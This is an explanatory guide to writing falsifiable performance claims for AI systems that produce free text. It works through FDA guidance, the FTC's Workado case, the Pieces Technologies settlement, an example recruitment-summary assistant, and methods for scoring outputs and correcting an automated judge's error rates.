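# Writing verifiable performance claims for AI systems with open-ended outputs

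## Why approval needs a specific claim and why open-ended output resists one

A performance claim states what a system does and how well, in terms that a test could show to be false. Developers of many products, such as drugs, aircraft and medical devices, must make such claims before they can sell them. They must state in writing what the product is for and what evidence there is that it works, and a reviewer must find that account adequate. Legislators have begun to extend the same requirements to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. This approach works well for software that sorts pictures into two groups, but much less well for software that writes free text, which can produce more different outputs than anyone could list or check. Both kinds are well documented in medicine, where regulators have cleared image-reading software for years and devices that write text have begun to reach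 the market.

### Who has to be satisfied

Approval regimes differ in who checks the evidence. Under the strictest arrangement, a public authority examines it and decides whether to approve the product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices, although it generally exempts those with the lowest risk. In the European Union, an independent organisation called a notified body often does the checking instead. National governments designate these bodies, and the manufacturer chooses and pays one. Under self-declaration, no outsider checks the product before sale. The manufacturer runs the tests, keeps the evidence on file and signs a statement that the product meets the law, as European manufacturers do for most devices in the lowest risk class. An authority may ask for the file later.

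All of these people need a claim they can test. A reviewer can't use "helps clinicians read X-rays with greater confidence", because hardly any test result would contradict it. The wording matters even more for self-declaration, because outsiders compare the product with the document only after it has gone on sale.

The claim's wording also determines which rules apply. Regulators start from the intended purpose ("intended use" in US device law), which is the use for which the developer offers the system, as stated in its documentation. The FDA uses this to determine whether a product is a medical device and how risky it is. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisers, warned that the agency may struggle to classify a device whose intended use is not well defined.

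### A product with two outputs

The FDA (2020) cleared FractureDetect, Imagen Technologies' software for finding broken bones in adults' X-rays, as substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The software labels each X-ray "Fracture: DETECTED" or "Fracture: NOT DETECTED" and draws a box around any fracture it detects.

Two numbers describe most of what such a product does. Sensitivity is the share of X-rays with a fracture that the software flags, and specificity is the share of X-rays without a fracture that it leaves unflagged. Imagen ran FractureDetect on 11,970 X-rays and measured a sensitivity of 0.951 and a specificity of 0.893, according to a company summary reproduced by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy. At those rates, if a hospital took 1,000 X-rays and 200 showed a fracture, the software would flag about 190 of the 200, miss about 10, and raise a false alarm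 on about 86 of the other 800.

A developer has to report both sensitivity and specificity, because either one alone is easy to make perfect. Software that printed "DETECTED" on every X-ray would have a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The French company Milvue reported the trade-off between the two for its detector, TechCare Trauma, in a summary that the FDA (2025) published. TechCare Trauma computes a confidence level for each finding and compares it with two fixed cut-offs. With the stricter cut-off, Milvue measured a sensitivity of 0.906 and a specificity of 0.900 on 4,109 X-rays of adults. With the looser one, sensitivity rose to 0.940 and specificity fell to 0.845.

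These numbers work because each result is one of only four kinds, depending on whether the film shows a fracture and whether the software flags it. The boxes complicate this slightly, and the FDA's rule for such software requires the developer to test the boxes' accuracy as well. The tester still needs films that resemble those of real patients, and a trustworthy answer for each. Milvue had two radiologists read every film independently and a third settle their disagreements. But anyone with new films and a similar panel could repeat the test and check whether the claim is wrong.

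### A product that writes

In June 2026 South Korea's device regulator approved M4CXR, a generative AI product that drafts preliminary reports on chest X-rays, as Kim reported in *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* (2026). Sensitivity has no obvious meaning for a draft report. A radiologist's report on a single X-ray may cover the size of the heart, a shadow on one lung, an old rib fracture and the position of a catheter, and recommend a further scan. Each statement can be right or wrong, some matter far more than others, and the worst error may be something the report leaves out.

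One way around this is to measure the doctors who use the model. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* describes a test of a similar product, AIRead, in which five radiologists interpreted 758 chest X-rays. With the model's drafts, they read each image 14 seconds faster on average, and their sensitivity for certain findings increased. These results are useful and testable, but they measure how five doctors perform with drafts, and sensitivity for a named finding reduces the text to a yes-or-no question. Neither result shows how often the drafts contain other kinds of errors.

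The set of all outputs a system could produce is its output space. FractureDetect's has two members, if one ignores the boxes. For a system that writes, a rough count is easy. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a report of 100 tokens, around 75 words. The number of possible strings is

50,000^100 ≈ 10^470,

against roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, so this overstates the problem. Suppose instead that only two tokens would make sense at each step. That still leaves 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30 reports, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years. One can even ignore wording and count medical content alone. If there are 30 possible findings, and a report can call each one present, absent or uncertain, there are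 3^30 combinations, about 206 trillion.

### Four difficulties

"Open-ended" covers four separate problems, and a cure for one may leave the others as they were.

The inputs to an open-ended system are hard to specify. Imagen could not list every possible X-ray for FractureDetect, but it could name the body parts, the views and the age group, and then collect films of each kind. A chatbot that accepts typed symptoms, laboratory values and a patient's history has no comparable set of categories. The FDA noted in 2024 that such a device may receive a combination of inputs that never came up during development, and it called evaluating every conceivable input unreasonable. Testing similar inputs is not a reliable substitute, because a slight change in phrasing can change the answer. Results on tidy test questions also don't necessarily carry over to messier ones. *Regulatory Science Innovation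 for Generative AI and Large Language Models in Health* (Ong, Ning et al., 2025) cites an evaluation on real hospital cases in which language models of the time diagnosed worse than clinicians, even though such models had scored well on medical licensing exams.

Because nobody can list every output of an open-ended system, nobody can list every way it can fail. A fracture detector can miss a fracture or report one that isn't there, but a system that writes can also end up doing a different job from the one intended. The FDA gives the example of a product meant to summarise a conversation between doctor and patient. If it adds a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned, it has in effect become a diagnostic tool. Craven (2024), in *Generative AI*, reported that an FDA scientist, Aldo Badano, told the agency's advisers that open-ended inputs and outputs make a product's intended use hard to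 define. One adviser, Peter Elkin, remarked that AI models "can do a lot more than they're being tested to do", and the advisers wanted developers to state whether a model's results are bounded or unbounded.

Several different outputs can also all be correct. "No fracture seen" and "The bones are intact" may be equally good answers for the same film, and a third report that adds a harmless observation may be good as well. A tester therefore cannot just count mismatches with a reference answer. Somebody has to judge whether each difference matters. Ong and colleagues observe that evaluation of language models often relies on subjective and largely qualitative assessments for this reason, whereas a diagnostic test has a measurable accuracy. Two careful judges may disagree about the same report, in which case the measured failure rate depends partly on who judged it.

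Finally, the same input can give different outputs because the software picks words partly by chance. A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "There is no", a model might give "fracture" 60%, "acute" 30% and "evidence" 10%. Ten runs from that point would almost certainly produce more than one continuation.

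Developers do this on purpose, because software that always takes the most likely token tends to write flat, repetitive text, and some products are meant to produce varied output. A setting called temperature (T) controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the three figures above become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and as T approaches zero the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. Two further settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. The FDA said in 2024 that a developer might include all three settings among the design details in its submission. These details are useful because a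 test at one temperature is weak evidence about behaviour at another.

Small chances of variation add up over a whole report. If the most likely option has a 90% probability at each of 100 steps, only 0.9^100 of runs, about one in 38,000, will choose it every time. Most of the variation may be harmless rewording, but some may not be. A given input therefore has its own failure rate rather than a simple right or wrong result, and one run gives only a single sample.

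Ong and colleagues note that outputs vary even when the temperature is set to zero. One known cause is rounding. Processors that add many numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time, which can slightly change the rounded result, and a tiny difference can be enough to swap two nearly tied tokens. Even if outputs were perfectly repeatable, a tester would still not know what happens when the next user phrases the question differently.

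### Foundation models

Developers of these products usually build them on another company's foundation model, a general-purpose model that can be used in many different products. That company trained the model on so much varied data that even its own staff cannot know everything in it. The FDA gives the example of one foundation model used in two medical products, one that identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image and another that discusses the image and the pathology report in conversation.

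A specific claim is harder to write because the device developer may be unable to find out how the model was trained and may have little control over when it changes. The FDA compares this to other off-the-shelf software, where the device manufacturer gives up control over the component's life cycle but remains responsible for safety. The parts the developer controls can change too. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails among the parts that may change over time. A test result therefore applies only to the finished product, in the version and with the settings the developer tested, even if proposals to license general-purpose models themselves are adopted.

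### Testing without a list

In August 2026 the FDA raised the problem publicly in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency wrote that evaluators have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs, but that the range of both may be too large for this to be practical with generative devices (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

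Even a very large set of cases can be sampled. Pollsters question a thousand people to learn about a country of many millions, and the size of the country hardly affects their margin of error. But pollsters have a definite population to draw from, and any two interviewers would record an answer the same way. Someone testing a device that generates text often lacks both a definite set of cases and a consistent way to score the outputs. Deciding which cases to draw and what counts as a failure is harder than dealing with the number of cases, and a specific claim has to specify both.

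Developers and regulators have four main routes to a claim they can test. In sampling-based acceptance testing, the output is unrestricted, testers draw cases by a rule fixed in advance, and the system passes if few enough of its outputs fail. A restricted output mode limits the system to outputs of a fixed form or from a fixed set, which makes it more like the fracture detector. A task-bounded wrapper is ordinary software around the model that limits which requests reach it and what its outputs can cause. Conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act is a legal procedure in which the developer shows, before sale, that a product meets the Act's requirements. The developer can use evidence from any of the other three routes in this assessment.

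## The parts of a testable claim

Suppose an assistant summarises job applications for recruiters. It condenses a candidate's CV, cover letter and answers to the employer's questions into about 150 words. A recruiter reads the summary before deciding whether to interview the candidate. The developer advertises "highly accurate summaries".

No test could prove that phrase false. If a buyer found mistakes in one of every ten summaries, the developer could reply that nine out of ten is highly accurate, that the mistakes were trivial, that the buyer's applications were unusual, or that the latest version has fixed the problem. To rule out such replies, the developer must specify ten things before testing: the exact system and version, the task, the users and use population, the definition of a material error, the metric, the acceptance threshold, the confidence level, the test method, the exclusions,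 and the date or event at which the claim expires. Government lawyers have challenged two American companies, Workado and Pieces Technologies, over precise-looking figures that lacked some of this backing.

### The system and the task

The claim has to identify the version tested, because the test result applies only to that version. Otherwise a buyer who measures a higher error rate than the developer advertised can't tell whether the developer was wrong or has since changed the software. The developer should give a version number and keep a record of that version's foundation model, prompt, settings and the code that extracts text from the candidate's files.

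People can be part of the system too. Pieces Technologies (2023), a company whose software drafts summaries about hospital patients, credited its low error rate partly to "human-in-the-loop supervision". If staff corrected drafts before anyone counted the errors, the rate measured the software and the staff together, and a hospital without those staff should expect a different rate.

A developer who leaves the task vague can test an easy job and sell a harder one. Recruiters might well ask the assistant to rank candidates or recommend whom to reject, and a test of summaries would reveal nothing about either. A first revision names the version and the job:

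> Version 2.3 of the assistant accurately summarises one candidate's qualifications and work history, using only that candidate's application.

"Accurately" is still untestable, and the sentence could apply to any application in the world.

### The users and the use population

The use population is the set of real inputs and circumstances to which a claim applies, and testers should draw their cases from it. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI program had written a text, and promoted it mainly for marketing copy and other plain-language writing. From late 2022 until June 2024, it advertised accuracy of up to 98.3% on its website, a figure that came from the wrong population.

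The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, traced that figure in its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*. According to the complaint, Workado had neither built nor tested the model inside its product. Students in Norway had built it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published their test results online. Workado took its 98.3% from the results on academic text. For non-academic text, the students reported a best accuracy of 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado's advertisements also named Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the students had used none of these to produce training text.

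The two lower figures measure different things. Accuracy is the share of all texts, human and AI, that the detector labels correctly. The 53.2% is a sensitivity, the share of AI texts labelled correctly, so it leaves out the human texts. The FTC confused the two when it announced the case in April 2025, giving 53% as the "accuracy rate", and one of its directors said the product "did no better than a coin toss". If half the test texts were human and both figures came from the same run, the detector labelled about 96% of the human texts correctly, whereas a coin toss would get about half of them right. A student afraid of a false accusation would care more about the 96%, while an editor trying to catch AI-written articles would care more about the 53.2%.

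Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order in August 2025. The company may not make claims about the effectiveness of its AI detectors unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. In the proposed order, the FTC (2025) defined competent and reliable scientific evidence as work that qualified people have carried out and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. The company must also keep its evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports.

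The developer of the recruitment assistant could easily repeat the mistake, for example by testing it on tidy CVs from recent graduates and then selling it to hospitals that hire experienced nurses from abroad. The developer should state what kind of application the claim covers and take the test cases from applications of that kind that employers have received. The users also matter, because a recruiter with the full application open beside the summary may notice an invented degree, but a manager who sees only the summary can't. The software fails equally often for both, but its failures do more damage when the manager uses it.

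### What counts as a material error

Many developers report a hallucination rate, which measures how often a language model makes up statements. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to treating hallucination as a yes-or-no property, because some made-up statements do far more harm than others. For example, if a summary of a medical consultation falsely reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, but a false report that the patient's wife was vomiting would probably have no effect.

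Counting every slip produces an alarmingly high number that is of little use to buyers. A developer who counts only serious slips must define "serious" before the test, or they will be strongly tempted to reclassify each failure as minor afterwards. Buyers need the definition too, because nobody outside the company can repeat the count without it.

In August 2023 Pieces Technologies announced that its software had written more than a million summaries, covering over 72,000 hospital patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. The announcement's heading gave the rate as "<.001", with no unit, which is the same rate if read as a proportion. By 2024 the figures were lower. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had advertised a critical hallucination rate below 0.001%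 and a severe hallucination rate below 1 per 100,000.

Those two later limits are equal and a hundred times stricter than the one from 2023. The 2023 limit allowed up to 1,000 severe hallucinations in a million summaries, and the later ones allowed up to 10. The numbers alone don't show whether the software had improved or the company had changed what it counted. The software may have improved that much, since the company said in 2023 that its error rate was falling rapidly and that it was on track for less than one error in a million summaries.

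The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces and announced a settlement in September 2024. His office alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were supplying patient data to the product. The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise with no financial penalty. Pieces agreed to be clearer about how it describes its products' performance, and to tell customers and users how to use the products and what harm they could cause.

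The company denied any wrongdoing. In a statement reproduced in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it said that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately and that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. According to the company, the agreement did not mention product safety and dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates under a severity-based risk classification. The company said it had spent several years building that classification because the industry had none for hospital summaries. That is a fair point, and the lack of a standard classification is also why the advertised rate was so hard to check. Press accounts of the settlement contain no rival measurement from the attorney general, and hospitals had two opposing statements about a rate they could not recalculate.

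For the recruitment assistant, the definition has two halves. A statement is unsupported if the application neither contains it nor directly implies it. It is material if it concerns the candidate's qualifications, employers, job titles, dates, skills or right to work, and if a recruiter could reasonably make a different interview decision because of it. "Five years as a site manager" is a material error if the application shows three years. "An enthusiastic candidate" is not, even if the cover letter is rather flat. With this definition, the developer can replace "accurately":

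> Few of the summaries written by version 2.3 of the assistant contain a material statement unsupported by the application.

### The metric and the acceptance threshold

To test a claim that uses the word "few", someone has to decide what to count and then set a number. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, argue that these decisions look technical but rest on judgments about which harms matter most. They identify four choices: selecting metrics, balancing them against each other, choosing representative data, and setting acceptance thresholds. Their example is software that examines images of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

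Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues begin with an app that claims to detect melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is rare. If 2 people in 1,000 had it, a program that told everyone they were healthy would also be 99.8% accurate while missing every cancer. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, so a developer who chooses this metric has made a moral judgment, perhaps without noticing. The developer could instead count each missed cancer as, say, 50 false alarms, but someone would have to justify that number, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service is controversial.

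Developers often report two metrics for such software. Recall is another name for sensitivity. Precision is the share of flagged moles that really are melanomas. It usually falls as recall rises, so the developer must balance the two. One common method merges them into a single F-score,

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall),

where a larger β gives more weight to recall. Suppose that detector A has a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.30, and detector B scores 0.60 on both. With β = 1, A gets 0.46 and B gets 0.60, so B looks better although it misses 40% of the cancers. With β = 2, A gets 0.66 and B still gets 0.60. The ranking depends on a setting that few buyers would think to ask about. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the effect of β isn't linear, which makes it hard for an outsider to work back from the score to the developer's priorities. Separate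 figures are more transparent, but they don't remove the judgment. The developer now has to decide how high each figure must be.

The choice of data matters because melanoma can look different in different populations. Developers usually try to match the test set to the full dataset in its proportions of, for example, men and women, or sick and healthy people. Matching each characteristic separately can still leave too few people with a particular combination, such as black women, and poor performance in that group may then go unnoticed. Several images may also come from one patient. Keeping them all in either the training set or the test set gives a better idea of how the software will do with new patients, but makes the proportions harder to match.

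The threshold depends on what the software replaces. If a hospital used it instead of yearly check-ups by a dermatologist for high-risk patients, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would require it to outperform dermatologists. If it only supplemented visits to a general practitioner, a lower score might be enough. Comparing software with people also requires deciding whether it has to match the average doctor or the best one. The EU's AI Act leaves this open, since it requires only an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems.

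The recruitment assistant's developer could count faulty statements or faulty summaries. If a summary contains 12 statements and each has a 0.1% chance of being a material error, independently of the others, about 1.2% of summaries will contain at least one. The developer could then truthfully advertise that 99.9% of statements are free of material errors and still miss a target of at most 1% faulty summaries. The summary is the better unit because recruiters make decisions about whole candidates.

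The developer also needs a claim, with its own threshold, about how often summaries leave out something the recruiter needed. Without it, an assistant that wrote "This person has applied for the job" every time would satisfy the claim about unsupported statements, even though its summaries would be worthless.

An overall failure rate can hide a much higher rate for one group in the data. A rate of 1% could mean 8% among the tenth of candidates with foreign degrees and about 0.2% among everyone else. A developer who suspects such a gap should test that group separately and report its rate.

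The threshold in this example is 1%. An employer that receives 20,000 applications a year would then have up to 200 candidates with a material invention in their summaries. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often recruiters misread applications without the assistant, which the developer should measure if it can. What the developer mustn't do is test first and choose later. Someone who measures 2.7% and then announces "under 3%" has described a result and set no standard that the product could have failed. The central sentence of the claim now reads:

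> At most 1% of summaries contain a material statement unsupported by the application.

### The confidence level and the test method

A lucky sample can make a bad system look good. Suppose that 5% of the assistant's summaries contain a material error. A test of 20 summaries would find no errors about 36% of the time, and the developer could truthfully report a perfect score. A confidence level limits how often this can happen. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, the developer must use a test that a system with a higher rate would pass at most 5% of the time. Such a test needs about 300 summaries, even if none of them fails.

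The test method covers how testers choose the applications, how many summaries they generate from each, who scores the summaries, and by what rules. If a claim leaves the method out, two honest testers can get very different results from the same software. Suppose a single summary has a 10% chance of failing. A tester who generates three for each application and keeps the best one will record a failure rate of 0.1%, if the three fail independently. Recruiters, who see one summary per application, will still get a failed summary about 10% of the time.

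Even a carefully described method may measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) collects recent complaints that tests of language models lack construct validity. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. A group led by the Oxford Internet Institute examined 445 benchmarks and criticised unclear definitions and weak analytical methods. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote in December 2025 that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured".

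Some of the clearest cases come from medicine. Researchers from the University of California and the University of Virginia criticised medical benchmarks built from licensing exam questions, arguing that a benchmark has to capture the real task it stands for. A team at Microsoft Research tested six leading models from 2025 on medical questions that came with images, then removed the images. The models often still chose the correct answer, and they also changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt. Newer models may behave differently, but the questions would still be flawed. If a model can correctly answer a question about a scan without seeing the scan, a high score is poor evidence that it can read scans.

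Tobey and colleagues separate construct validity from generalisation, which concerns whether results carry over to other settings. Workado's figure failed on generalisation because the students' test did measure the detection of AI-written text, but in academic writing, and the company applied the result to marketing copy. A developer can also make the opposite error and test the right material with the wrong measure. The recruitment assistant's developer, for example, might ask recruiters to rate real summaries from one to five. Recruiters who haven't checked the applications will probably reward fluent writing, even if the summary includes an invented degree. Counting the words a summary shares with a human-written one has a similar weakness, because "has a driving licence" and "has no driving licence" differ by a single word. To measure unsupported statements, somebody has to compare each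 statement with the application.

The wording can also create the gap. If the developer runs the right test for unsupported statements but then advertises "99% accurate summaries", buyers will assume the figure covers omissions too. The simplest remedy is to advertise what the testers counted, in this case unsupported statements.

### Exclusions and expiry

The developer may have good reasons to leave some applications out, for instance if the assistant's software extracts text badly from handwritten pages or scans. If the claim omits this exclusion, some employers will use the assistant on scans that nobody tested. The developer could also drop awkward cases after seeing the results. An exclusion should therefore depend on something that a recruiter or the software can check before anyone reads the summary, such as the language, file type or number of pages. "Excluding unclear applications"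 doesn't meet this requirement, because almost any application looks unclear once the assistant has got it wrong. Buyers also need to know what share of applications the exclusions remove. If scans are excluded and make up a third of an employer's applications, the claim covers only the other two thirds.

Without an end date, a claim may stay on a website long after the tested version has gone. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) in the Workado case, the company's evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". The analysis doesn't specify how recent the evidence must be, so developers have to set their own limit. For the recruitment assistant, any change to the model, the prompt or the settings should suspend the claim until someone repeats the test. The claim also needs a fixed end date, because job applications can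 change while the software stays the same. For example, candidates may adopt new CV formats or start hiding instructions to the AI in their files.

With every part in place, "highly accurate summaries" has become this:

> Recruiters use version 2.3 of the assistant to summarise a candidate's qualifications and work history from their application. At most 1% of summaries contain a material statement unsupported by the application, under the published definitions of "material" and "unsupported". The claim covers English-language applications for office jobs. It excludes handwritten or scanned documents and applications longer than ten pages. The developer tests the claim at 95% confidence on a random sample of applications that client employers received in the previous six months, with one summary per application. Two trained recruiters compare each summary with the full application, and a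 third settles disagreements. The claim lapses after 12 months, or earlier if the developer changes the model, the prompt or the settings.

The full claim is too long for a banner, but the developer can advertise the sentence containing the 1% figure and link to the rest. The FTC's proposed order against Workado included a similar requirement. Within a day of making a claim about a detector, the company had to post a description of its supporting evidence on any of its web pages about that product.

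## Scoring free text as pass or fail

The recruitment assistant's developer claims that at most 1% of summaries contain a material unsupported statement. Testing this means marking each 150-word summary as a pass or a fail. Testers can check each statement against a source, score the text against an expert's list of requirements, compare it with professionals' work, or run a program that checks it. The scorer can be a person or an automated judge, which is a language model that scores another system's outputs. An automated judge costs little enough to use on every output, but at a failure rate near 1% its false alarms can easily outnumber the real failures.

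### Checking each statement against a source

The scorer splits the summary into statements short enough to be either true or false, then looks for each one in the source. "Site manager in Leeds from 2019 to 2024" becomes separate statements about the job title, the place, the start date and the end date. The summary fails if any statement contains a material error.

Splitting an answer into statements can introduce errors, especially if software does it. "Go to hospital if the pain gets worse" becomes different advice if the software keeps only "Go to hospital". *MedScore* (2025) compares several splitting methods on medical answers. In a hand check of three chatbot answers, 81.3% of the statements produced by one method, FActScore, were faulty. Three answers are a tiny sample, but a developer should inspect the statements before relying on any score built from them.

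The choice of source can affect the score even more. When FActScore was used to split the same chatbot answers into claims, 32% were correct when checked against GPT-4o's stored knowledge, 45% against a collection of medical texts, 81% against a doctor's reply to the same question, and 84% against a medical language model. Summaries are easier to score because they only need to be checked against the application.

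Checking each statement in a text against its source misses every omission unless the scorer also checks the source against the text. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports both checks for 450 machine-written notes of medical consultations. Two clinicians compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript with the note. They found 191 unsupported sentences among the 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) and 1,712 omissions among the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%). Of these, 84 unsupported sentences and 286 omissions were major errors, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or care. Checking only for unsupported sentences would have missed 77% of the major errors.

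Without a transcript to work back from, someone has to decide what a good answer should contain. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) had a language model extract facts from documents found by a search and rate each fact's importance. A judge then checked which facts the answer covered. On one set of prompts, the documents supported 33% of the statements made by an older model, GPT-4o mini, and its answers covered 7% of the facts. Both figures depend heavily on which documents the search found.

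### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria, written before the test, that the scorer marks as met or unmet. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a set of rubrics for 65 research questions, with about 14 criteria per question. Each criterion has a weight from 1 (a nice-to-have detail) to 3 (a core finding). The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

A weighted score can hide a serious failure. Suppose a rubric has five criteria of weight 1, seven of weight 2 and two of weight 3, for a total of 25. A text that misses one of the two core findings, which have weight 3, still scores 22 out of 25, or 88%. One remedy is to make some criteria mandatory, as *KWBench* (2026) does for professional tasks. It also checks each rubric against the mistakes people are likely to make. The rubric is too easy if an answer containing those mistakes would still meet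 every mandatory criterion.

Rubrics are good at catching omissions because they list what the output must contain, but they miss errors that nobody foresaw. For example, a summary with an invented degree could meet every criterion about the candidate's real qualifications. The recruitment assistant's developer therefore needs statement checks to catch invented facts and a rubric to catch omissions.

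Good rubrics are expensive. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Language models can write criteria far more cheaply, but *Xpertbench* (2026) warns that a model grading with such criteria may reward a style that resembles its own training data over professional merit. In tests on legal work, *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) found that models' main weakness was picking the important criteria from a pool of candidates, rather than coming up with them.

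### Comparison with professionals

Raters can also score machine-written and human-written texts side by side. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* reports average correctness scores of 4.52 out of 5 for a model's notes and 4.90 for physicians' notes. The model's notes received a score of only 3 in 13 of 150 ratings, compared with 2 of 150 for the physicians' notes. Readers can't tell from either average how many notes contained a material error.

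Preferences also don't show how serious a failure is. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites research in which machine summaries were as good as experts' in 45% of cases and better in 36%. In the other 19% they were worse, perhaps slightly and perhaps dangerously. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that clinicians' own notes contain at least one error and four omissions on average. Comparison with experts therefore helps in choosing an acceptance threshold, but the raters still have to count failures, and they will miss any omission common to both texts unless they read the source.

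### Checks that a program can run

A tester can check some outputs by running them. If a system writes code, the tester can execute it on inputs with known answers. If it does a calculation, ordinary software can repeat it. These checks cost almost nothing and usually give the same verdict every time.

Automated checks cover only what somebody thought to program. For the recruitment assistant, software could confirm that every year in the summary also appears in the application. That check would pass a summary that presented a graduation year as the start of a job, and it would not detect a missing licence. A developer can use such checks to catch some failures with little effort, but needs another method for the rest.

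### Human raters

Raters should not know which version of the system wrote a text or what result the developer hopes for. In a comparison with professionals, they also shouldn't know which texts people wrote. Each rater should finish before seeing anyone else's marks, including an automated judge's. Otherwise, agreement between raters may only show that one followed the other.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs on which two raters give the same mark. Some of that agreement is luck, so researchers often report kappa:

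κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If raters agree on 80% of items and would agree on 65% by chance alone, kappa is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43.

When failures are rare, raw agreement makes raters look much more consistent than they are. Suppose two raters each fail 10 summaries out of 1,000, but only 5 of the 10 are the same. They agree on 99% of the summaries, but chance alone would give 98%, so kappa is about 0.49. They disagree about 10 of the 15 summaries that at least one of them failed. The failure rate is 0.5% if both raters must fail a summary for it to count, and 1.5% if one is enough. With a threshold of 1%, the rule for settling disagreements decides whether the product passes, so the developer must set that rule before the test.

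Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments in which physicians marked a single criterion as met or unmet. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, mostly over borderline answers. Differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and removing the votes of seven outliers barely changed the disagreement rate.

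Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that raters would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Developers can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by giving raters the whole source and a precise definition of a material error. This is unlikely to eliminate disagreement, because missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation.

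A third rater can decide the remaining disputes, as in the recruitment assistant's claim. Asgari and colleagues used a senior clinician for this. But the third rater sees only the disputed cases, so they can't catch an error that both of the others missed. To estimate how often that happens, the developer can slip in summaries with known errors and count how many the raters find.

### How a judge's errors distort the result

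Suppose the recruitment assistant's true failure rate is 1%, and an automated judge catches 90% of failures (its detection rate) and wrongly flags 2% of good summaries (its false-alarm rate). Out of 10,000 summaries, 100 are failures, and the judge catches 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 good ones. The developer sees 288 flags, an apparent failure rate of 2.88%, which is nearly three times the true rate.

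The raw rate isn't always too high. For this judge, it overstates the failure rate whenever the true rate is below about 17%. Above that, missed failures outnumber false alarms and the raw rate flatters the system. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, therefore object to the common practice of reporting raw judge scores. They recommend a correction that epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

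corrected rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Here that gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), which is exactly 1%. But the developer has to know the judge's error rates, and a small mistake about false alarms does great damage:

| False-alarm rate the developer assumes | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.56% |
| 2.0% (the true value) | 1.00% |
| 2.5% | 0.43% |
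| 3.0% | −0.14% |

A developer who believed the false-alarm rate was 2.5% would report less than half the real failure rate, and one who believed it was 3% would calculate a negative failure rate, which is impossible.

To estimate the judge's error rates, people score a sample of outputs and the developer compares the judge's marks with theirs. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty from this sample in the final confidence interval. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the standard error of the corrected rate is

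√[p(1 − p)/n + r²D(1 − D)/m₁ + (1 − r)²F(1 − F)/m₀] / (D − F),

where p is the share that the judge flags among n outputs, r is the corrected failure rate, and D and F are the detection and false-alarm rates. The human-labelled sample contains m₁ failures and m₀ good outputs.

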